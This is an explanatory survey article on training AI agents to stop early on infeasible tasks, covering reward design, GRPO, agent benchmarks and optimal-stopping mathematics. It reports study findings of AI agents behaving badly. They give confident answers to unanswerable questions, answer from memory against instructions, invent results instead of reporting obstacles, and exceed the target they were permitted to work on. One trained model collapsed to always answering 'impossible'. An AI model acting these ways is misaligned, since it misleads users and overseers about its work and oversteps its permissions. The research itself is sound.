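# Rewarding AI agents for stopping early when a task cannot be done

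## Why does a reward for success alone give an agent no reason to stop?

An AI agent is a language model that acts in an environment through tools. A person gives it a task, such as repairing a fault in a program or booking a journey. In each turn, the model issues an action (a search, a command or a request to other software) and reads the result that the environment returns before acting again. The full record of one attempt is called a trajectory, or a run. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of research on training such agents, gives a range of 10 to more than 100 turns per run. In one set-up that the survey cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs.

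An agent that keeps working on an impossible task wastes computing time and may do damage. It could instead use a stop action to end the run and report that it cannot complete the task. Whether and when an agent uses this action depends largely on its training, particularly on the reward, the score that each attempt earns. The most common kind of reward is for success alone, and it gives the agent no reason to stop.

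### Four situations that go by one name

People call a task "infeasible" in four rather different situations, and not all of them call for a stop.

Sometimes nobody could do the task in the environment as it stands. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines such tasks strictly, as those that require a capability the tools and environment lack. Its example is a payment task without a working payment tool, even if other tools remain. More skill, more time or another try would not help. The agent should stop and name what is missing, because somebody else may be able to supply it.

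A task may also be possible but beyond this particular agent. The agent should stop in this case too, but it should ask for a stronger agent or a person. Research on getting language models to admit ignorance has a way to label such cases. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) counts a question as known if the model answers it correctly before the new training and as unknown otherwise, and the trained model should decline the unknown ones. These labels can be wrong, since an agent that succeeds on one attempt in twenty will still fail sixteen times in a row 44% of the time. They can also go out of date, because a task beyond the agent at the start of training may be within its reach by the end. Rewarding the agent for stopping on whatever the initial model failed could therefore teach it to abandon tasks it was about to master.

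A task can also be impossible because the budget is too small. A limit of 50,000 tokens would cut off the average run in Zhang's software example long before the end, though nothing is wrong with the task or the agent. A larger budget would fix this. If nobody will grant one, the agent should stop as soon as the shortfall is clear, since using the rest of the budget achieves nothing unless half-finished work has some value.

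In the remaining situation, the task is feasible, but an earlier mistake has doomed the run. For example, the agent may have overwritten the only working copy of a file or built forty turns of work on a misread instruction. The right response is to end the run and restart the task, since a fresh attempt might succeed. This holds only if restarting restores the starting conditions. If the agent has deleted a customer's records from a live database, the second attempt begins without them, and the task may now be impossible for anyone.

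### What a well-timed stop trades off

Stopping early on an impossible task saves the compute that the remaining turns would have used. In Cheng and colleagues' payment example, recognising the missing tool at the outset uses less than a tenth of the compute of a failed run. Stopping also avoids side effects, such as messages sent and files changed during an attempt that could not succeed. But an agent that stops when in doubt will sometimes stop on a task it would have completed.

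An agent can thus make two kinds of error. A false continue is carrying on with a task or run that cannot succeed, and a false abort is stopping a run that would have succeeded. Cheng and colleagues define the false continue rate as the probability that the agent treats a task as feasible, given that it is infeasible. The false abort rate is the fraction of runs the agent stops among those that would have succeeded.

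Either rate alone is easy to reduce to zero, since an agent that never stops commits no false aborts and one that always stops commits no false continues. The mix of tasks also matters. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 tasks, of which 100 are infeasible and 900 are tasks it would complete if left alone. Cutting its false continue rate from 50% to 10% avoids 40 futile runs. If the same change raises its false abort rate from 1% to 10%, it completes 81 fewer tasks. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much a futile run wastes and how valuable a finished task is, and any rule for when to stop has to weigh the two.

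Neither rate measures how late the agent stopped. Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a verdict before the work begins. In a longer run, the agent may find the obstacle only after some turns, and both rates count a stop at turn 5 the same as a stop at turn 95, although the later one uses 90 more turns.

### What the success-only reward pays

An agent's policy gives a probability to each possible next action, based on the record of the run so far. In reinforcement learning, the agent makes many attempts, each attempt earns a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make the actions in the better attempts more likely. In the simplest setup, the agent gets one reward at the end of the run, equal to 1 if the task is complete and 0 if it is not, whatever the reason.

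Suppose an agent earns 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise, and has a 1% chance left of success. If it stops, it earns 0. If it makes one more attempt, it earns 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01 on average. The length of the attempt doesn't matter, because the reward doesn't depend on the number of turns. In general, if *p* is the chance of success from here on, continuing is worth *p* and stopping is worth 0, so stopping is never better than continuing, and is equally good only when *p* is exactly 0.

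*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves the equivalent result for exam-style questions. If a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", then abstaining is strictly worse than the best guess, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. The proof assumes that every question has some response that would earn the 1. An infeasible task breaks that assumption, so stopping and continuing earn the same reward. But an agent is seldom certain that *p* is 0, and any doubt gives another attempt the higher expected reward.

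The same incentive exists when developers compare finished models. Among ten influential evaluations, Kalai and colleagues found only one, WildBench, that gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. In their example from SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made far fewer errors.

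### How GRPO turns the arithmetic into habit

To see what this does to a policy, one needs the training algorithm. A prominent one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used it to train a well-known reasoning model, with rewards for correct final answers and correct formatting and none for the reasoning in between. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same task (16 per question for DeepSeek-R1) and scores each attempt against the group. The score, called the advantage, is

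*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

where *r*ᵢ is the reward of attempt *i*. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that attempt more probable and a negative one makes them less probable. Two brakes keep the policy from lurching: the algorithm limits how much a single update can gain from changing an attempt's probability, and it penalises drift from a reference model.

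Suppose an agent makes 16 runs at one hard task. Eight stop early, eight carry on, and one of those that carry on succeeds. The mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the sample standard deviation (dividing by 15) is 0.25. The successful run gets an advantage of 0.9375 / 0.25 = 3.75, and each of the other fifteen gets −0.0625 / 0.25 = −0.25. Because of the one success, the eight runs that carried on have an average advantage of +0.25, while the eight that stopped average −0.25, so the update makes the agent less likely to stop early.

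If each continuing run has only a 1% chance of success, about 8% of groups like this contain a success. In the other 92%, every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0. *RePO* (2025), a paper on reusing earlier samples in GRPO, lists this as a weakness of the method, which gets little or no signal from tasks that are much too hard or much too easy. A stop earns the lowest possible reward, so its advantage is negative in groups that contain a success and 0 in the rest.

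When a task cannot be done, every attempt in the group gets a reward of zero, so the agent learns neither to stop nor to continue. Its behavior on such tasks comes from what it learned on solvable ones, where continuing can lead to a reward.

GRPO also gives every token in a run the same advantage, regardless of when the run went wrong. As Zhang points out, one wrong tool call at turn 3 therefore gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. In the group of 16, a run that stopped at turn 5 for a good reason and a run that wrongly continued to turn 100 both receive −0.25.

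### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect of this kind of training on how often a model declines to answer. They took four small open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, three from the Qwen2.5 family and one Llama 3.1, and trained them on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They used Proximal Policy Optimization, the older method that GRPO simplifies. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a refusal. Every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

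They then tested the models on questions that have no answer, such as word problems with a necessary number left out. All four models refused less often after training. On UMWP, a human-labelled set of such problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% before training and 8% after it, and the other three models declined 1% or less after training. The "tax" in the title is that as the models improved at mathematics, they more often gave confident answers to questions that have none.

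The remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, on which "I don't know" earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these versions, for instance by deleting a key condition or making it vague. The table shows models' refusals on unanswerable problems (UMWP) and accuracy on ordinary problems (MATH-500) after standard training and after the mixed training.

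| Model | Refusals, standard | Refusals, 10% unanswerable | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 70% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 72% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 70% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 43% | 40% |

The remedy more than restored Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's willingness to decline. The model had declined 30% of these problems before any of this training and now declined 85%. Although all the unanswerable problems in its training were mathematical, Qwen2.5-7B's refusals also rose from 1% to 94% on SelfAware, a set of unanswerable factual questions. The smallest model barely changed when 10% of its training problems were unanswerable, and it needed 30% before its refusals reached about 90%.

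Most losses in accuracy were five percentage points or fewer, but the three Qwen models lost seven to ten points on AMC23, which has only 40 questions. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on ordinary problems fell from about 55% to 45%. Accuracy counts both wrong answers and false aborts as failures, so these figures don't show how much of the loss came from false aborts. Some false aborts would be expected, because about 13% of o3-mini's rewritten problems failed a manual check, so training may sometimes have rewarded the model for declining problems it could have solved.

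More recent models show a similar pattern, though the comparison is less controlled. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six pairs of models, each with one version trained to reason at length and one trained to follow instructions. A prompt told all of them that information might be missing and that they should abstain if it was. The reasoning versions did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, while the instruction versions overall did better. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the gap to the reasoning training. But the versions differ in more than a reward, and one of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, was trained on another model's written reasoning. Shi and colleagues' before-and-after design is better evidence that the reward itself causes the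 harm.

Both teams used single questions, where the information is missing from the start and a model can decline in one sentence. An agent meets its obstacles over many turns, and neither experiment tested whether success-only training also makes agents less likely to stop, though the arithmetic strongly suggests it would. The closest evidence on agents that carry on too long comes from Tsvilodub and colleagues, who measured where in its reasoning a model identifies the missing information. The models did so within about the first quarter of the text at most, then kept writing. When the team trained four small models with a GRPO reward that penalised reasoning past that point, abstention improved by 14.7% on average and the reasoning became 44% shorter.

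## Do today's agents notice in time that a task cannot be done?

An agent that knows a task is hopeless but carries on anyway only needs to learn to stop, while one that doesn't know must also learn to recognise the signs. Two studies from 2026 measured what agents that use tools already notice. One tested whether they notice, before starting work, that they lack a tool they need, and the other tested whether they notice partway through that a run is going to fail.

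### Tasks with a missing tool

To test the first ability, Cheng and colleagues needed many impossible tasks. To create them, their pipeline, FeasiGen, removes the tools that every successful run used. Removing a tool at random doesn't reliably make a task impossible, because the agent may find another way to do it.

The team began with 2,327 tasks from four public benchmarks, each with a fixed list of tools. Three strong models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) attempted the tasks. A tool counts as critical to a task if every successful run of that task called it. For example, if one model looks up a customer, checks the stock and places an order, while the others skip the stock check, the critical tools are the lookup and the order. Deleting the critical tools from the list should make the task infeasible. The team kept only the 1,036 tasks that all three models completed and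 that had at least one critical tool.

Two people who had built such agents checked a sample of 283 tasks to see whether any remaining tool could still do the job. They confirmed that 268 (94.7%) were infeasible. In eight of the other 15, a remaining tool did much the same work as the one removed. For example, the pipeline removed a dictionary from one task but left a wiki and a search engine. The error rate of about 5% is small compared with the differences between models.

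The team told every model to first check whether the available tools could complete the task. If they couldn't, the model was to reply only with the word STOP and the name of what was missing. The instructions also forbade workarounds and answers from the model's own knowledge. This is an easy version of the problem because the model is told to look for a gap and is given the full list of tools. The table gives the results, averaged over the four benchmarks.

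| Model | False continue rate | Success on original tasks | Tokens used when it stopped | Tokens used when it carried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 51.1% | 1,300 | 6,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 50.1% | 1,700 | 3,900 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 59.0% | 2,700 | 7,200 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.9% | 59.2% | 3,600 | 9,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 59.6% | 3,000 | 8,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.4% | 56.5% | 3,800 | 10,300 |
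| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 58.0% | 2,400 | 8,700 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 61.1% | 58.4% | 2,500 | 8,600 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 57.9% | 1,800 | 8,900 |

Even the best model carried on with almost a quarter of the infeasible tasks. The worst results came from τ-bench, where the agent serves airline or shop customers over several turns. DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried on with 99.1% of the infeasible tasks there.

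The two models with the lowest false continue rates also completed the fewest of the original, feasible tasks. They may be more willing to stop on any task, in which case some of their failures on feasible tasks were false aborts. Cheng and colleagues did not report false aborts separately, so we can't tell from the table.

Carrying on used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping. Each model stopped on some tasks and carried on with others, so the ratio also reflects any differences between those tasks. The token amounts are also small, because no run lasted more than 10 turns. Stopping early could save much more in runs as long as the software repairs in Zhang's survey.

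In 91 of the 100 false continues that Cheng and colleagues read, the model gave a final answer directly, without calling any of the required tools. They suggest that the models had memorised answers to these public benchmarks. They describe such cases as tasks completed correctly, but the counts they give equal the totals for all false continues (223 of the 1,036 tasks for GPT-5.5), so it isn't clear how many answers were right. A reward meant to stop agents from working for hours on hopeless tasks may not stop them from answering from memory against instructions.

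Larger models did not reliably do better. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model had a higher false continue rate than the 70-billion version, while the largest Qwen3.5 model did better than the smaller ones. Cheng and colleagues conclude that each family's training matters more than its size. If so, changes in training could also improve results. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) supports the general finding. Open models did notably badly when a needed tool was removed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did poorly. The models handled openly contradictory requirements far better than missing information. A model can read a contradiction in the text, but it has to work out what the task needs to notice that something is missing.

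### Planning first

That may explain why dividing the work between two models helped so much in Cheng and colleagues' tests. One model, the planner, breaks the task into steps and lists the capabilities it requires, and a second, the executor, calls the tools. Working alone, Qwen3.5-122B carried on with 57.8% of the infeasible tasks. With the same model as planner and GPT-OSS-120B as executor, the rate was 2.6%. The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of executor. Pairs with GPT-5.5 as planner carried on with 12.6% to 17.5% of the infeasible tasks, whichever model was the executor. The paper's summary figure, a fall from 54.6% to 17.5%, compares DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone with the same model working under a GPT-5.5 planner.

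These pairs ran only on infeasible tasks, so their low rates don't show how often the planners would reject feasible ones. Cheng and colleagues give the pairs a combined score for both kinds of task, but they take the success rate on feasible tasks from the executor working alone. This assumes that the planner never blocks a task the executor could have done, so the score would not fall if a planner rejected feasible tasks.

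### Asking the agent at every turn

In longer work, an agent often meets the obstacle only after it has started. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether agents can predict failure during a run. They recorded a model working on a task with no budget limit. Then, for every turn except the last, they gave the same model the record up to that point, the number of tokens it had used and a budget for the whole task, and asked how many more tokens it would need to finish. The model could answer with a range, such as 900 to 1,100 tokens, or with the word "impossible". They used recordings because asking a model during live work also uses tokens, making it harder to separate the tokens used for the estimate from those used for the task.

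Five models were tested in four environments. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. Search-R1 consists of questions that need several web-style searches, and SWE-bench consists of software repair tasks. Warehouse simulates a business with limits on money, time and storage space.

Lin and colleagues scored the answers in three ways. The first score measures how well the model tells runs that will succeed from runs that won't. It uses F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's "impossible" answers that are right, say) with recall (the share of truly impossible cases it catches). Averaging the F1 for "impossible" and the F1 for "feasible" stops a model from scoring well by always giving the commoner answer. The second score is the F1 for "impossible" alone, which shows whether the model raises the alarm when it should. The third applies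 to runs that succeeded and rates the range from *L* to *H* against the number of tokens actually still needed, *R*:

score = max(0, 1 − (*H* − *L*)/*R*) if *R* lies between *L* and *H*, and 0 otherwise.

If the agent still needed 1,000 tokens, a range of 900 to 1,100 scores 0.8. A range of 500 to 1,500 scores 0 because it is too wide, and a range of 600 to 900 does not include 1,000.

Here, a point in a run counts as possible only if that run went on to succeed within the budget, and as impossible otherwise. Unlike "infeasible" in FeasiGen, "impossible" therefore also covers feasible tasks where a mistake has made success impossible in that run, as when a Sokoban player pushes a box into the wrong corner.

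The definition also makes some late alarms unavoidable. If a run goes wrong at turn 9, the correct answer at turn 2 is "impossible", although the agent cannot yet tell this from its record. A fairer measure of waste would start from the evident turn, the first turn at which the agent's record is enough to conclude that the task is infeasible. Lin and colleagues did not mark this turn.

### How late the alarm comes

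Even with that allowance, the results are poor. On runs that failed, the models still predicted success in more than 70% of cases after using 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when there was little left to save. In all 20 model-environment pairs, the models underestimated how much more of the budget they would use more often than they overestimated it. Within an environment, weaker models tended to be more optimistic.

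Agents' success rates correlated only weakly with the quality of their estimates (about 0.35). Claude Opus 4.7 answered the most Search-R1 questions correctly (75.8%), but its estimated ranges contained the true cost 23.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 71.1% correctly, and its ranges contained the true cost 36.5% of the time. More capable agents will therefore not necessarily be better at knowing when to stop.

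*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found that models were too optimistic about software tasks. Eight models forecast their token use before starting, and all of them underestimated it. The models also generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all eight failed than on the 230 that all eight solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues think the models probably had no reliable way to recognise a task they couldn't solve. But harder tasks take longer anyway, so the extra token use is weak evidence by itself.

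In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) took 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs. They asked a second copy of the working model to estimate the chance of success at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through each run. The estimates fell as the runs went on, and Claude Opus 4.5's average dropped from 58% to 17%, below its actual success rate of 27%. But they fell almost equally in runs that succeeded and runs that failed, with the two averages staying within five percentage points of each other. An agent that stopped whenever the estimate fell far enough would have abandoned runs that were going to succeed about as often as runs that were going to fail.

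The models in one study were too hopeful for most of a run, while those in the other grew doubtful without good reason. Lin and colleagues offered "impossible" as an answer, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked for a probability. The studies also used different tasks and model versions. Neither gives much reason to trust an agent's estimate of its chances halfway through a hard software task.

### Stopping at the first alarm

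Lin and colleagues nonetheless tested the simplest rule, that an agent ends the run the first time it answers "impossible". They applied the rule to the recorded runs and counted the tokens it would have saved in failed runs. In the table, the false-abort rate is the share of estimates that were wrongly "impossible".

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped early | False-abort rate |
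|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

The overall success rate fell by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. However, a single false alarm at any turn ends a run, so the false-alarm rate per estimate understates the risk to a run. The losses were also concentrated in Warehouse, where GPT-5.2 raised 176 false alarms over the 64 runs that met their targets. Each run had ten estimates, so those alarms must have occurred in at least 18 runs, and the rule would have ended at least 28% of the successful runs.

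The results on SWE-bench were better. No model raised a false alarm in 512 estimates, and the savings ranged from 7% for Qwen3-235B to 51% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Search-R1 most models saved almost nothing, because the runs were too short. All these savings were measured on replayed runs and leave out the extra computation a live agent would need to make an estimate at every turn.

### Training the judgement

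Lin and colleagues also tried to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to make better estimates. They used recorded runs of single-box Sokoban puzzles with a budget of 2,500 tokens, and tested the model on 380 points from these runs, half of them possible and half impossible. Before training, it judged feasibility correctly 25.5% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, and the model hardly ever answered "impossible", so many of its answers were probably not in the required form.

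Supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce correct answers, raised the figure to about 90% with only 794 examples. Lin and colleagues infer that the model already had the ability and needed to learn how to express it. Estimating the remaining cost was harder. In the best version that they trained further with GRPO, the estimated range contained the true cost 37.4% of the time after supervised training and 46.8% after GRPO. The feasibility judgement stayed at about 90%.

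The reward for this second stage, which the paper's appendix sets out, was:

- 1.8 × max(0, 1 − (*H* − *L*)/*R*) for a range that contained the true cost, if the run went on to succeed within the budget
- 0.2 for the answer "impossible", if the run went on to fail or overspend
- 0 for anything else.

Lin and colleagues made the reward for answering "impossible" small so that the model would not learn to give that answer every time. But in two runs where they applied GRPO to the untrained model, without the supervised stage, the model ended up answering "impossible" to every question.

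Half the training points were impossible, so always answering "impossible" earned 0.2 half the time, or 0.1 on average. The untrained model's answers averaged 0.021 on the test set, because its ranges seldom contained the true cost and were often wide when they did. It could not earn the larger reward of up to 1.8, so the small reward for giving up was the best it could get. Supervised training made the larger reward attainable, and the version trained on the narrowest ranges averaged 0.277 before any reinforcement learning.

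In a third run without the supervised stage, which the team marks as invalid, the model gave single numbers instead of ranges. It still distinguished possible from impossible points 90.5% of the time, as well as the supervised versions. Reinforcement learning alone may therefore be able to teach this judgement, and the model may have failed to give ranges because good ranges are hard to produce.

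The training did not carry over well. Models trained on one environment kept only 17% to 36% of their reward in another, and a version trained on SWE-bench judged feasibility correctly 28.9% of the time. All of this training rewarded answers to questions about recorded runs, and no model learned to end a run of its own.

### Noticing without stopping

That last step can fail even when the agent has understood the problem. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, gave GPT-5.5 64 blocked command-line tasks. Some lacked a prerequisite, some had conflicting requirements, and some had an obstacle that appeared only once work was under way. One task, for example, asked the agent to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. GPT-5.5 named the true obstacle in 54 of the 64 tasks, but in only 26 of them it also formally abandoned the task for the right reason,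 without inventing a result. It knew of the obstacle and kept going in at most 28 tasks, since some of those may have failed only on the form of the report or the stated reason.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, instead attribute the problem to overconfidence. When they let models choose whether to take on tasks where failure was penalized, the choices were roughly rational given the models' own estimates of success. But those estimates were too high, and for several leading models they got worse during multi-step tasks. The two findings are compatible, since deciding whether to begin a task is different from abandoning one that is half done. However, this finding calls for training agents to estimate their chances more accurately, while the earlier one calls for training them to make better use of what they already know.

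Newer models behave better in at least one respect when they get stuck. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released after those above, describes a test with difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-6 Astra went beyond the target it had permission to work on in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. The test did not measure how long agents kept working on impossible tasks, which an agent can do for hours without exceeding its permissions.

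Chen and colleagues also tried to close the gap without retraining the model. An automated search rewrote the prompts and control software around GPT-5.5 and kept the versions that most often stopped correctly on blocked tasks. On the command-line tasks used for the search, correct stops rose from 45.3% to 93.8%. The method did much worse on customer-service tasks for a shop. On tasks outside the search, correct stops stayed at 8 out of 32, while completed feasible tasks fell from 19 out of 32 to 9. When the search also rewarded completing feasible tasks, the agent completed 19 and stopped correctly on 10 of the blocked ones. Each figure comes from a single run per task, so the gain of two correct stops could easily be chance, but the loss of ten completed tasks is less likely to be.

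## When is stopping the right decision?

Partway through a task, an agent must decide whether another turn is worth taking, based on evidence about whether it can finish, such as a missing file or a string of failed attempts. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem, in which someone gives something up for each further observation and chooses when to stop and collect a payoff. A person selling a house faces one when deciding whether to accept an offer or pay another month's costs in the hope of a better one.

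Completing the task earns the agent a reward of 1. Ending the run and reporting failure earns the stop reward, *s*, and each turn subtracts the step cost, *c*. Under the success-only reward, *s* and *c* are both 0.

### Comparing a stop with everything that could follow

Suppose the agent has just finished a turn without completing the task. It can stop and earn *s*, or pay *c* for another turn and see what happens. The cost of earlier turns doesn't matter, because the agent has paid it either way. Write *V* for the highest reward the agent can expect from this point on, and *V*′ for the same quantity after one more turn. Then

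*V* = max( *s*, −*c* + E[*V*′] ),

where max picks the larger of the two quantities and E averages over everything the next turn might return, weighted by probability. If the next turn completes the task, *V*′ is 1. This is a Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. The agent should stop when *s* is the larger quantity.

*V*′ is the larger of the value of stopping and the value of continuing, so the value of continuing now includes the chance to stop later, when the agent knows more. A rule that leaves out this chance undervalues continuing and can make the agent stop too early.

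If the run has a turn limit, one can solve the equation backwards. At the limit the agent can only stop, so *V* equals *s*. That gives the value one turn earlier, and so on back to the start. But the amount of calculation grows very fast. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter, notes that even ten possible results per turn over 20 turns make the problem too large for a computer. An agent's tools can return almost any text, so practical methods replace the full record with a summary, such as the probability of success, or look only a few turns ahead.

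*STARE* (2026) gives the equation for agents that answer questions about long videos. Its version accounts for the agent not knowing in advance how much computation the next step will take, because a tool call may return little or a great deal. It also includes the computation used to decide whether to stop, which Lin and colleagues left out when they calculated savings from replays in their experiments.

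### A worked example

Suppose an agent is trying to repair a program. Before it begins, the chance that the task is feasible is 0.6. If the task is feasible, each turn has a 0.2 chance of completing it, regardless of earlier turns. If the task is infeasible, no turn will complete it.

Each failed turn is weak evidence that the task is infeasible. The chance of *n* failures in a row is 0.8ⁿ if the task is feasible and 1 if it is not. The odds of feasibility start at 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so after *n* failures they are 1.5 × 0.8ⁿ. After five failures the odds are 0.49, so the probability of feasibility, *p*, is 0.49/1.49, or 0.33.

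Now compare stopping at once with taking one more turn and stopping if it fails. The turn succeeds with probability *p* × 0.2, and success earns 1 instead of *s*, a gain of 1 − *s*. The turn is therefore worth taking only if

*p* × 0.2 × (1 − *s*) > *c*.

With *s* = 0 and *c* = 0.02, the agent should continue only while *p* is above 0.1. After 11 failures *p* is 0.114, and another turn gains 0.0228 on average, slightly more than *c*. After 12 failures *p* is 0.093 and the gain is 0.0187, so the agent should stop. The table gives the result for other rewards and the share of feasible tasks that the agent abandons.

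| Stop reward *s* | Step cost *c* | Agent stops after | Feasible tasks abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 12 failed turns | 7% |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 10 failed turns | 11% |
| 0 | 0.05 | 7 failed turns | 21% |
| any value below 1 | 0 | never | 0% |

The best policy thus accepts some false aborts. With a penalty of 0.05 per step, the agent gives up on a fifth of the tasks it could have completed, because working long enough to finish them would mean spending too many turns on infeasible tasks. A false-abort rate of zero would suggest that the agent was working too long.

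When turns carry no penalty (*c* = 0) and the stop reward is below 1, the agent never stops. With *s* = 0.3, an agent that gives up after 10 failures earns 0.675 on average, and one that gives up after 100 earns 0.720. The longer run finds a few more solutions, and on infeasible tasks the agent collects the same 0.3 at turn 100 as at turn 10. A flat stop reward alone therefore doesn't encourage the agent to stop early. With a turn limit, the agent does best to work up to the limit and then report failure. Without one, it never stops on infeasible tasks, so it never collects the 0.3.

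When each turn carries a penalty, a reward for stopping moves the stopping point from 12 failures to 10 in the table. But the penalty creates the reason to stop early, and setting either the penalty or the reward badly has risks. For example, Lin and colleagues' untrained model learned to answer "impossible" every time.

Failures matter in this example only because they change the estimate of *p*. An agent that knew the task was feasible would gain 0.2 × (1 − *s*) − *c* from each turn, no matter how many times it had already failed. With *s* = 0 and *c* = 0.02, that gain is 0.18, so the agent should keep trying until it succeeds.

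*Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) studies a similar problem, in which a model writes several answers to one question and keeps the best. If the spread of answer quality is known, the best rule is to stop once an answer scores above a fixed threshold, beyond which the expected improvement from another draw isn't worth the extra compute. The paper's method, which estimates the spread as it samples, matched the quality of a fixed number of draws with 15% to 35% fewer. Every draw in that setting produces a usable answer, whereas an agent may have produced nothing usable after ten failed turns.

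### When one turn ahead is far enough

The calculation in the example looked only one turn ahead, but here it gives the same answer as the Bellman equation, which accounts for every later turn. After 12 failures another turn isn't worth its cost, and it is worth even less after each further failure because *p* keeps falling. Any plan to continue must have a last turn, and dropping that turn improves the plan because it costs more than it gains. The same argument then applies to the turn before it, and so on until no turns are left.

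*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* proves that looking one turn ahead is optimal in any monotone problem with a turn limit. A problem is monotone if, once the one-turn comparison favours stopping, it will keep favouring stopping whatever happens next. The result also holds without a limit if, as here, the reward has an upper bound and the costs only accumulate.

The chapter also shows that an agent using the one-turn comparison can stop too early but never too late, provided its probabilities are right. If taking one more turn and then stopping is better than stopping now, continuing is right in any problem. If it isn't, a longer plan might still be better than stopping now.

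Real tasks often break the monotone condition, because a single turn seldom completes the work. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in choosing how many tools to give an agent before it starts. If a task needs two tools and each subtracts 0.1 from the score, adding only one loses 0.1 without completing the task, so a one-step comparison favours stopping. Adding both earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The paper's method learns to compare the current set of tools with the best larger set. On τ-bench's shop tasks, it cut the number of information-reading tools available to the agent from 7 to 4.4, with about the same success rate. The method chooses tools before any of them run, so it does not address what an agent should do once results arrive.

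An agent with several possible approaches faces a different problem, which researchers have studied as the search for a hidden object. In *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, Ross (1968) considers an object hidden in one of several boxes, with a known probability for each. Searching a box costs money and may miss the object even if it is there. Ross proves that when the reward is the same for every box, the best strategy is either to search a box with the highest chance of finding the object per unit of cost or to stop.

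*Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* studies the search for an object that may be in a place nobody can search, which is like a task that cannot be done. Each failed search makes the object more likely to be in any of the other places, so a place that was not worth searching may become worthwhile. The paper shows that if the penalty for giving up meets a certain condition, the best stopping rule for *m* places is found by looking *m* steps ahead. An agent with three untried ways to fix a program may likewise need to consider all three together before it gives up.

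A turn can also be valuable for the information it provides. Suppose the repair agent, after 12 failures and with *s* = 0 and *c* = 0.02, can use one turn to check with certainty whether the task is feasible. The check completes nothing, so in the one-turn comparison it is a loss of 0.02. But if the task proves feasible, the agent can expect 0.9 from then on, since it will need five turns on average at 0.02 each. The chance of that is 0.093, so the check has an expected gain of 0.093 × 0.9 − 0.02, or about 0.064, and the agent should check before giving up.

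An agent should do even better if it checks at the start whether the task can be done. In the example, the best policy earns 0.41 on average without a check and 0.52 with a check on the first turn. The gain comes from what economists call option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more.

### Cutting off a model's reasoning

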